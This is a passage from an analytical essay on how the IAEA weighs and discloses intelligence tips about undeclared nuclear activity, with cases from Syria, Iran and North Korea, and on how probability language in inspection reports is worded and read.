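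The IAEA gave its first account in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). Syria had let inspectors enter every building at Dair Alzour and take samples, but had provided no documents about the destroyed building. It had also kept inspectors out of three other locations that member states had linked to the site. Satellite images showed landscaping work and the removal of large containers at these locations shortly after the agency asked to visit them. The agency acknowledged that this activity might be unrelated, but if it was a clean-up, the agency's request had prompted it.

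The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the building was military and that the uranium must have come from Israeli missiles. It pointed out that one sample contained three particles while four others, taken within 30 metres, contained none. This was reasonable to ask about, and the agency requested information from Israel, which provided none.

The agency published its conclusion in May 2011, in a second report with the same title (2011). It combined several kind of evidence:

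- The building had about the same dimensions as the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Images from two member states, taken soon after the bombing, appeared to show a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The agency bought its own radar image, which was consistent with them as far as its resolution allowed.
- Pumps at the river could supply enough water to cool a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts. Syria said that they served a civilian water treatment plant five kilometres away. But images showed no connection to that plant before the bombing, and Syria installed one afterwards.
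- The shape and distribution of the uranium particles made it improbable that they came from missiles. Inspectors also found graphite, which reactors of this type use in large quantities, but the particles were too small for a purity test.
- Syria said the building had been for missiles. The agency looked at its hatches, materials and water supply and thought this unlikely.

In the usual terms for tips, the claim was corroborated but unverified. The images of the building's interior came from governments with a stake in the outcome, but the agency itself had seen the pumps, taken the samples and bought the radar image. It also tested the accused state's explanation in detail, as it had with Iraq's aluminium tubes, but this time the explanation failed.

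In the report, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the information available. The agency said it had too little information to assess the three other locations. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

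### What the new Syrian government revealed

The Assad government finally allowed inspectors to take samples at the three related locations in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that these samples also contained processed uranium. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government agreed to give the agency unrestricted access.

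On 17 July 2026, Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about an undeclared site. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, went there with inspectors in August. According to an Associated Press story relayed by Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, Grossi said they had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* puts the finished fuel at 8,808 rods weighing about 55 tonnes, and the rest was scrap and waste.

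At Dair Alzour, workers dug up cooling equipment that the agency called consistent with a nuclear reactor. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) also quotes the agency's findings that, of the three other locations, one was connected with making fuel and another with planned reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Governments had correctly told the agency in 2008 that these locations were related to the reactor.

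Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" and would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons. But he added that the former government's intentions could not be judged (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding of non-compliance. Excavation continues, and a statement by the Nordic and Baltic States (2026) notes that some sample results are still pending.

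The Nordic and Baltic governments said, fairly, that the new report confirmed the agency's earlier findings. In *IAEA Verification Activities*, Maslov and Ustinov (2020), two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, had named Syria as a case in which the agency relied mostly on third-party information. They argued that the agency should avoid such cases because they split the Board. If the agency had taken this approach in 2011, it would have withheld a conclusion that turned out to be correct.

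An almost finished reactor needs fuel, and the discovery also shows that tonnes of it lay outside safeguards for nearly 19 years, including during a civil war. Natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a bomb, but a state with a suitable reactor could use it to make plutonium. The agency found the fuel because a new government chose to report it, and an inspectorate can hardly plan on such reports.

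### Fordow

Iran told the IAEA in a letter on 21 September 2009 that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, President Obama announced at a summit in Pittsburgh, alongside the leaders of Britain and France, that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The three governments had given the agency their evidence only the day before. American officials told reporters they had known about the site for several years.

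The officials explained that they had watched Fordow without disclosing it until they were confident that Iran was preparing the site for centrifuges. In its early stages Fordow was a set of tunnels that could have been for almost anything, and Iran could have said they were for storage or conventional weapons. After the mistakes about Iraq, another false accusation would have done enormous damage. Iran also partly determined the timing. The officials said they went public after Iran discovered that the site was no longer secret.

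The delay in disclosing Fordow meant that the accusation was accurate when it was made. Inspectors visited in late October 2009 and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges but with none installed. Three thousand centrifuges are far too few to fuel a power station, but they could produce enough material for about one bomb a year. Russia and China, which often resist pressure on Iran, voted for a critical Board resolution that November. They probably would not have done so if the accusation had been about an empty tunnel.

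Earlier disclosure might also have prompted Iran to abandon the tunnel and start again somewhere that nobody was watching. Intelligence agencies would then have lost a site they were monitoring without stopping the project.

One disadvantage of the delay was that inspectors could not observe the early construction and had to piece together its history afterwards. Iran said that it had decided on the plant in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Because Iran's letter came four days before the announcement, Iran could also claim that it had declared the plant voluntarily. Its lawyers relied on an old rule that required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that Iran was still bound by a newer rule, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one.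 Iran kept the plant anyway and was enriching uranium there by early 2012.

The three governments can defend their delay over Fordow better than the United States can defend its delay over Syria. They told the agency before the plant operated, and inspectors arrived while everything was still there. But wanting more certainty is mainly a reason to hold back a public accusation. A confidential briefing a year earlier could have let the agency compare the intelligence with its own files and buy satellite images without telling Iran. The governments evidently did not trust the agency to keep the secret, or did not want it to question Iran before they were ready. That summer, while France was still keeping Fordow secret from ElBaradei, French officials were complaining that he had withheld his staff's assessment of Iranian weapons research.

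### The warehouse at Turquzabad

In early 2018, Israeli agents broke into a building in Tehran and took a large archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed some of it at a press conference on 30 April, a few days before the United States announced it was leaving the nuclear deal with Iran. Israel gave the documents to the IAEA. On 27 September, Netanyahu complained to the UN General Assembly that, months later, the agency had not asked Iran a single question or demanded to inspect any new site.

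He then revealed the location of a warehouse in Turquzabad that, he said, held nuclear equipment and material. He said Israel had already shared this information with the agency. He also said Iran had been emptying the warehouse since the theft of the archive and had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material in August.

Amano replied on 2 October that the agency sent inspectors only where it needed to. In a passage quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, he said that the agency used all relevant information but took none of it "at face value". He did not indicate whether inspectors would visit the warehouse.

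IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019. Laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium, although Iran had declared no nuclear material at the site. The agency reported the finding to its Board in November 2019 without naming the location. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency, and Iranian officials later raised the possibility of sabotage. In 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from its old programme at the site until 2018.

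Critics of the agency can point out that more than four months passed between the speech and the sampling, and that Israel had supplied the information even earlier. By the time inspectors arrived, the containers were gone. Inspectors could tell from the samples that processed uranium had been there, but not how much or where Iran had taken it.

The agency's defence is that making an accusation before the General Assembly does not verify it. Israel was one of Iran's main adversaries and was openly campaigning against the nuclear deal. If the agency had sent a team as soon as Netanyahu named an address, any government with a grievance could have expected the same response.

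This is a good defence of Amano's public caution, because he had no grounds to tell the world that Iran was hiding uranium. But it is a weaker defence of waiting to take samples, because inspections are meant to test suspicions and do not require proof. The agency could check old satellite images of the warehouse without alerting anyone, and if they showed containers leaving, that was a reason to hurry. Iran was also applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the agency did not need a special inspection.

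Even so, it is unproven that the agency waited too long. It has not published when Israel gave it the address or what it did before February. If Netanyahu's dates were right, inspectors who went to the warehouse the morning after his speech would still have missed the 15 kilograms. Israel had already revealed at its April press conference that it had Iran's archive, which gave Iran reason to start moving anything the archive might lead to.

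The archive caused another dispute in 2020, when the agency asked to visit two more undeclared locations. Iran refused, arguing that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services created no obligation for it. In June the Board called on Iran to provide access. Maslov and Ustinov note that this was the first safeguards resolution in almost ten years that the Board had to put to a vote, with Russia and China voting against and seven countries abstaining. The agency said in its reports that it had rigorously corroborated its information, but it did not mention the archive. Iran let inspectors in later that summer, having known for months which two places they wanted to visit.

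### Natanz and the effects of publishing first

Outsiders sometimes disclose a site before the intelligence supplier or the agency does, as the National Council of Resistance of Iran did with Natanz and Arak in August 2002. The United States had reportedly already briefed the agency. If so, both were keeping quiet, and the public learned of the sites from a group with an obvious interest in embarrassing Tehran.

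Publication let the agency question Iran about Natanz without exposing any government's source. Iran put off a visit until February 2003, but it could not hide enormous underground halls or a pilot plant that already contained more than a hundred centrifuge casings. The group had inaccurately described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. In December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to identify it as a likely enrichment plant.

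The publicity was less helpful at smaller sites. The group also named the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran refused to allow sampling there in early 2003, and by the time inspectors got permission in August, it had extensively renovated the building. Their samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported parts, and much of the uranium does seem to have come from them, but in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.

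The damage from early publicity therefore depends a lot on what there is to hide. A state can deny access to a large enrichment plant or a reactor but can't secretly move it, whereas it can empty a warehouse or strip a workshop in days. Renovation seldom removes every particle, as the samples from Kalaye, Turquzabad and Dair Alzour show, but it can remove the equipment and bulk material that would reveal the scale of the activity. The agency therefore has more reason to keep a tip confidential and to sample quickly when the tip concerns something portable.

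### Who should have acted sooner

In Syria and at Fordow, governments held the information back, and no reform inside the agency could have made them share it. When Hans Blix argued for using outside intelligence in December 1991, he also wanted to call on all member states to share what they knew about violations. He proposed that a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, receive this information. Western governments supported him, but many developing countries objected that the agency would come to resemble Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. Maslov and Ustinov note that the Board did not respond to his call to member states in its February 1992 decision.

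The United States therefore broke no clear rule when it kept its intelligence about Syria to itself. The treaty's members agreed in 2010 that states with concerns about a violation should share them with the agency, but did not require it. A binding duty would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders cannot tell what a government knows or when it became sure. Better protection for secrets might have persuaded the three governments to share what they knew about Fordow earlier. It would probably have made less difference over Syria, where officials also feared a war and Israel was preparing an attack.

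Syria was responsible for most of the later delay. The United States withheld its evidence for about a year after it became convinced, whereas Syria kept inspectors away from the three related locations for roughly 16 years. The agency could have formally tested Syria's refusal by requesting a special inspection, but it never did. Syria could have refused that too, as North Korea had in 1993.

At Turquzabad the agency already had the information, so its own procedures matter more. It could record when each tip arrives, buy satellite images immediately, and set a date by which officials must either request access or write down why they are waiting. A short delay for checking can be worthwhile, but officials should have to justify it again if the images show trucks at the site. The agency could later give the Board the dates without revealing the source. Amano could then have answered Netanyahu's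 complaint with a record of what his staff had done, and the Board could have judged whether careful checking explained the delay.

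## Partial disclosure and the wording of uncertainty

When Netanyahu named the warehouse at Turquzabad, Amano had more choices than silence or an accusation. An agency with an unverified tip has at least six ways to disclose some or all of what it knows, listed here from the least public to the most:

| Option | Who learns what | Whether the accused can answer | How easily it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
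| Private question to the accused state | The accused learns that the agency is suspicious, and usually about which site | Yes, but it may have to guess at the evidence | Seldom, since an accused state rarely wants publicity |
| Closed briefing | Selected governments hear the claim and may see photographs or documents | Only if somebody invites it | Fairly easily by word of mouth, though the papers can stay in the room |
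| Restricted report | Every government on the Board gets the agency's written account | Yes, at the Board or by letter, once it has read the report | Very easily, often the same day |
| Public statement that questions remain | Everybody learns that there is a problem, but few learn what it is | Barely, because there is no specific claim to rebut | The statement is public, and reporters will look for the rest |
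| Public allegation with a stated level of confidence | Everybody learns the claim and how sure the agency is | It can dispute the claim, but not evidence it hasn't seen | The claim is public, and the agency comes under pressure to reveal its source |
| Release of the evidence | Everybody sees the evidence, including other states with something to hide | Yes, in detail | Only the source's identity is still secret, and the evidence may give it away |

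A closed briefing doesn't have to alert the accused, as questioning them privately would, but the people in the room may not know the innocent explanation, such as that a suspicious building in a photograph is a cold store. Announcing only that questions remain can be unfair to an innocent state, even if it seems cautious, because readers imagine the worst and the state has no specific claim to deny.

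The threshold rule for publishing also works for each option separately, if F and M count only the harm that option would cause or prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a private question does 5 units of harm if the tip is false and prevents 50 if it is true. Asking is then better than silence once the tip has a 9% chance of being true. If the corresponding figures for a closed briefing are 30 and 60, its threshold is 33%. For a public allegation, with figures of 300 and 100, the threshold is 75%. A tip with a 34% chance of being true therefore justifies the question and, barely, the briefing. The agency can disclose more if better evidence arrives, but it can't take back what it has already disclosed.

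### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

The IAEA tried several of these options in turn with North Korea. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement only came into force in April 1992. In May, North Korea gave the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) says the country also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed that this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990.

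Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the plant. The composition of plutonium depends on how long its fuel spent in the reactor, and waste from the same operation should match it. The North Korean samples did not match, and they suggested that the plant had run several times. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two mismatched gloves whose partners had to be somewhere. He could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

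North Korea had allowed this sampling voluntarily. Former agency staff recalled in the PNNL conversations that the technique was new to the agency, which had begun using it because of Iraq, and that the North Koreans had no idea how much it could reveal. North Korea found out when the agency confronted it with the results. An inspectorate may therefore need to protect its own methods as well as those of the governments that give it intelligence.

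Outside intelligence then suggested where the missing waste might be. In September 1992 agency officials visited two suspected sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. They dismissed one as unrelated to nuclear work. The other seemed to be a one-storey building containing some military equipment. The agency later saw satellite pictures taken during its construction, which showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Another location had the layout of a waste store and closely resembled a site that inspectors knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Pictures from that autumn showed that somebody was covering it with earth and had removed the road to it and planted trees.

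The samples made these pictures much more persuasive. In the earlier example, a single report raised a 5% prior to 34%. If samples have already raised the probability of undeclared waste to 60%, the same report would raise it to 94%. The evidence also came from two separate sources, the agency's analysis of North Korea's own material and pictures taken by American satellites. Blix added that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide.

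For about seven months after the first discrepancies appeared, Blix mainly tried to settle the matter with North Korea directly. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, he asked for another visit, this time with sampling. He relied on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site, because a visit by invitation seemed less dramatic than a special inspection. When North Korea did not agree, he sent a mission to Pyongyang in January. On 9 February he formally requested a special inspection, naming two sites and attaching a list of the discrepancies.

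The Board saw the satellite pictures in closed session later that month. One former inspector recalled in the PNNL conversations that Board members were used to making statements, but now had to sit quietly through a presentation of the evidence against one state. The Board called for access on 25 February without taking a vote. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty.

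North Korea had a reasonable chance to answer the part of the case based on the samples. The agency had given it the discrepancies in writing, and North Korea's atomic energy minister brought experts to Vienna just before the Board met. North Korea responded to the pictures by saying that the sites were military and the intelligence was fabricated. In January it had also objected to any use of information from a third party. The agency's team replied that the samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the two sites.

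The minister also complained that Blix had "internationalized" the matter by taking it to member states before the two sides had finished consulting. He asked Blix to circulate his letters to the Board's members. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which went to all member states in April, reproduced several of North Korea's messages in its annexes, so readers could at least compare the two accounts. In one of those messages, North Korea accused Blix of joining a hostile country's plot.

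The combined evidence persuaded the Board quickly, and Fischer thinks the use of the pictures set a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence. The agency had claimed only that it had "reason to believe" the sites were related to nuclear waste. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused access that the Board considered essential. Even if the agency had been wrong about the pictures and inspectors had eventually found only army stores in the basement, the refusal would still have been a violation.

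But the evidence was not enough to get inspectors into the building or to establish how much plutonium was missing. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and then restricted even routine inspections. At talks that September, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), North Korea demanded that the agency apologise, rescind its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account.

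In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in such disorder that inspectors could hardly reconstruct the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the plutonium programme but in practice delayed access to the two sites for at least five years. In Fischer's view, the United States had decided that it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production.

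The closed briefing was probably not the only cause of the withdrawal announcement. North Korea also cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and it had already turned down several quieter requests for the same access. Keeping the matter private for longer might have delayed the crisis, but it would also have given North Korea more time to disguise the sites with landscaping.

### The UN Panel of Experts and its successor

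North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. A UN Panel of Experts investigated violations from 2009. As Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains, the Panel reported twice a year on how states were implementing the sanctions, until Russia vetoed its renewal and its mandate expired on 30 April 2024. That October, eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

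The UN Secretary-General appointed up to eight experts to the Panel, including one from Russia and one from China. When such a group agreed on a finding, Russia and China could not easily dismiss it as American propaganda. But Russia could also abolish the Panel, and did so while North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. Outside governments cannot veto the new team, but they don't have to accept its findings.

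The two bodies also attribute violations differently. UN guidance from 2006 asked expert panels to corroborate their findings and, where possible, give those they accused a chance to respond. The Panel could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it wrote to governments and companies and often printed their replies. Its language could be guarded, as in March 2024, when it reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies. The new team is more direct. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, it found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit.

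38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) says the team's report on these thefts drew on submissions from member states, private-sector intelligence and open sources. This mix could provide real corroboration, because outsiders can check most cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers. Establishing who controls the accounts is harder. Many of the eleven governments share intelligence with one another, so their agreement about who controls the accounts may rest on far fewer than eleven independent sources.

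The governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team issue its findings in their own names, which at least makes them accountable for mistakes. In January 2026, North Korea complained through state media that the team's work was illegal and irrelevant to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). North Korea had rejected the UN sanctions too, so a formal right of reply might not have produced a better answer. Such a right would matter more to a shipping company or bank in another country that was wrongly accused in a report.

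In one of its reports, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team criticises Russia for undermining a non-proliferation system that Russia once upheld. The criticism is fair, but governments close to Russia are unlikely to see the team as neutral.

### What the standard formulas mean

The IAEA tries to limit this kind of suspicion by using much the same phrases for every country, mainly from its annual Safeguards Statement. The statement's wording has become more careful over time. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the agency generally declared in early statements that nobody had diverted any nuclear material under safeguards, though it sometimes added that this conclusion was not absolute. After Iraq, it reported only that it had detected no event indicating that such material had been diverted. For 1999, it introduced a "broader conclusion" for two states where, after evaluating all its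 information, it had found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities.

"No indication" describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden plant, and an agency searches for one and finds nothing. If the search would find such a plant 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 4.5%. The agency could truthfully write "no indication" in both cases.

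Partly for this reason, the agency draws the broader conclusion only after a long evaluation. For 2018, 129 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and 70 of them received the conclusion. The agency did not necessarily suspect the other 59, because it might not have finished evaluating them. The agency acknowledged in a 2002 document that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the annual reports.

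"Not in a position to conclude" means the agency lacks the evidence to offer reassurance. In February 1993, Blix told the Board that his staff were not in a position to confirm that North Korea's declaration was correct and complete. In May 1994, when North Korea was unloading the reactor, he used similar wording as a warning. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted him as writing that the agency would soon lose its chance to set aside fuel rods for measurement, and would then "not be in a position to verify" how much plutonium the country had produced.

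The agency has since used similar language about Iran. The phrase is true whether the state is guilty or merely uncooperative, so using it can't raise a false alarm in the strict sense. The wording can still badly harm an innocent state, since the Board can refer a state to the Security Council on these grounds alone.

Officials may also go further when they speak to reporters. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Blix telling a news conference that the samples had "raised the suspicion that some plutonium was being used for weapons development". The samples showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared, but could not show what it was using the plutonium for.

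"Very likely", the phrase the agency used in 2011 about the Syrian reactor, expresses a probability, but the agency gave no percentage. Other organisations define the phrase numerically, but their ranges differ. On the US intelligence community's scale it means 80–95%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several other scales and lists 90–95% for the European Food Safety Authority and 90–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A government that wanted at least 85% confidence before supporting sanctions could not tell from the American definition alone whether "very likely" was enough. The verdict on the Iran annex, "overall, credible", is even harder to translate into a number.

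### How readers interpret probability words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the American scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer had in mind.

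The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. One group saw only the phrase. A second could click on a link to a table of definitions, and a third could hover over the phrase to see its probability range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues then measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If somebody took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, the two ranges shared 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, so the overlap was 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this punishes precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely inside the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. They re-analysed the data by asking how much of each participant's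 range fell within the official one:

| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure | Best estimates inside the official range, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

In both analyses, putting the numbers in the sentence helped a great deal, while putting them elsewhere helped only a little. One reason is that readers often don't look at numbers placed elsewhere. Only 47% of the people with a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two of the eight sentences.

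Participants agreed least with the official scale on "unlikely". Their best estimates for the two negative phrases also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for the positive ones. This is awkward for an inspectorate, which may often need to tell governments that a violation is unlikely.

The participants were not diplomats and had no stake in the answers. Experts don't necessarily agree with one another either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high. Similarly, an inspector who thinks hidden enrichment plants are very rare might call one "likely" at 30%, and a minister could read the word as 75%.

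Bracketed ranges can themselves be misunderstood. Mandel and Irwin point out that a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" may take the range for the analyst's estimate of this particular event, when it is only the official definition of "likely". The analyst might think the probability is 75–85%, which straddles two of the official categories. Mandel and Irwin suggest that organisations could drop the words and give only the analyst's own range. In a separate experiment with 1,202 people, they found that numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement than words alone.

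Intelligence analysts often resist giving numerical probabilities because numbers suggest scientific measurement. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that tried using them in its forecasts from 2004 to 2011. The staff objected at first but got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial reported that using them made the staff pay more attention to their judgements. An inspectorate would face more pressure than this unit did, since an accused state would demand to know how the inspectorate had arrived at 90% rather than 80%.

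A percentage also doesn't show how good the evidence is. An agency could be 85% confident because of its own samples or because it trusts two governments that may share an informant. The estimate based on samples would probably change less when new information arrived, and the accused state could check it more easily. The agency would therefore need to describe the kind of evidence next to the number. The phrase "not in a position to verify" has no corresponding probability, so an agency using it would have to explain what inspectors had asked to see, what the state had refused, and what the inspectors could no longer find out.

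## Reporting on Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

By May 2025 the IAEA had been asking Iran for six years about four undeclared sites, including the warehouse at Turquzabad. The previous November, the Board had told Grossi to produce a full assessment by spring, using all the information available. He sent the resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), to the Board on 31 May. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to justify the attack.

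### What the May 2025 report was based on

Inspectors had visited three of the four places in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to an earlier IAEA report (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise the agency's other conclusions in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, but they quote the report extensively.

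| Site | What inspectors found | What else the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Uranium particles | Iran stored nuclear material or equipment from its old programme there from 2009 to 2018 |
| Varamin | Uranium particles | Iran ran a small uranium conversion plant, then cleaned it out in late 2003 and early 2004 and shipped the equipment away |
| Marivan | Uranium particles | In 2003 Iran tested explosives for an implosion bomb, four times with full-scale hemispherical systems |
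| Lavisan-Shian | No samples, because Iran had cleared the site too thoroughly | In 2003 Iran machined uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start a bomb's chain reaction, and tested them |

The particles confirm that processed uranium was at three undeclared places, but they can't show that somebody drilled a piece of uranium metal in 2003 to make part of a bomb. The agency needed documents, photographs or witnesses for that. Albright and colleagues note that the agency holds the entire archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018.

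Iran replied within three days in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), arguing that the agency's main conclusions came entirely from Israel, a "staunch enemy" that had killed Iranian scientists. It objected in particular to photographs of alleged neutron detectors at Marivan and to a single poor satellite image that the agency had used to trace containers from Varamin to Turquzabad.

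"Entirely" is an exaggeration, since the agency's own inspectors collected the particles. But Iran was right that outside information mattered most for the claims about weapons. The inspectors' evidence was weakest at Lavisan-Shian, where the agency made one of its most alarming claims. The agency's own accounting gave that claim some support. It assessed that the metal came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal made at a laboratory in Tehran, and it couldn't account for all of this uranium.

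Iran also complained that several claims were new to it, including those about the neutron sources, some gas cylinders at Varamin and a match between particles from the laboratory and from Turquzabad. The agency had asked about the particles for years and said it had given Iran detailed information to explain its questions. But if Iran's complaint is accurate, the Board received some of the new conclusions before Iran could answer them.

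Iran said that saboteurs had contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin, that its security services had recently found clues to this, and that supporting documents might follow. It was therefore asking the agency to accept unverified intelligence from a party with a strong interest in the outcome. Iran had objected to the agency's use of Israeli material on the same grounds.

The IAEA dated Iran's "structured" programme to the period up to the early 2000s and found "no credible indications" of a similar undeclared programme in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* emphasises this finding and notes that American intelligence agencies agreed. The IAEA also had no information on whether Iran had carried out a planned test of a complete bomb design with natural or depleted uranium in its core, or had built a larger conversion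 plant.

Albright and colleagues thought the report was too narrow and wanted the agency to assess all of Iran's weapons work, including work after 2003 and the origins of Fordow. Iran objected that the report covered too much, since the Board had closed its inquiry into past weapons work in 2015. The Arms Control Association rejected Iran's argument, reasoning that Iran still had to account for missing uranium regardless of what the Board had decided about the programme that once used it.

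### The vote and the attack

Grossi presented the report on 9 June in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said the agency couldn't determine whether the material from the undeclared sites was still outside safeguards. He couldn't offer assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped settle the matter. He also said the agency "cannot ignore" a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. His prepared remarks on Iran left out the finding that there were no credible indications of a current undeclared programme.

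On 12 June the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance, and that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). As with North Korea in 1993, the Board could reach its finding without deciding whether every piece of outside intelligence was genuine, because Iran had to explain the particles even if somebody had forged a photograph.

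Israel attacked Iran between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Grossi told the Board on 13 June that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. A few days later, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT, he told CNN that his report was hardly a basis for military action and that the agency had no evidence Iran was building a bomb. Both statements are consistent with the report, but he made these points much more prominently after the bombing had begun than in his remarks to the Board.

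RT's *Iran blames IAEA chief's 'betrayal' for strikes on nuclear sites* quotes Iranian spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei, who accused Grossi of writing a "biased report" that Western governments used to pass the resolution. Iranian state television's Press TV (2025) made the slightly weaker claim that the attackers used the resolution to try to justify themselves.

Israel attacked the day after the vote, which suggests a connection. The vote can't have started the planning, because an air campaign against several nuclear sites takes much longer than a day to prepare, but it might have affected the date. The Board had set the deadline for the report months earlier, and by 6 June analysts were openly discussing the coming resolution. A government that wanted a finding of non-compliance before it attacked could therefore predict roughly when it would have one.

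There is better evidence that Israel used the report to justify its attack. Before the attack, Israel presented the confidential report as proof that the Iranian programme wasn't peaceful, according to *Israel*, an article from the Jewish news service JNS. When the bombing began, Israel claimed that Iran was on the brink of developing a weapon. The agency's figures on enriched uranium showed that Iran was close to having the material for several bombs, but not that it had decided to build one, and the agency had found no credible indications of a current secret programme.

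Israel might have attacked without the report, so whether the report caused the attack is a separate question. The accusers rely on the order of events and on what other governments did with the report. They offer no evidence of what the Israeli government would have done if Grossi had delivered a milder report or the Board had voted no. The report may have made it politically easier to attack, but it is unproven that this changed the decision.

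The agency's defence is that it has to report what it finds. The Board had asked for this assessment, and Grossi had no authority to withhold it on the grounds that a member state might misuse it. If he had that authority, a state with violent enemies could break its safeguards agreement and expect the agency to keep quiet. A government that disliked a finding could also suppress it by threatening war.

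I'd be wary of taking this defence too far, however, as it doesn't cover every choice of emphasis.

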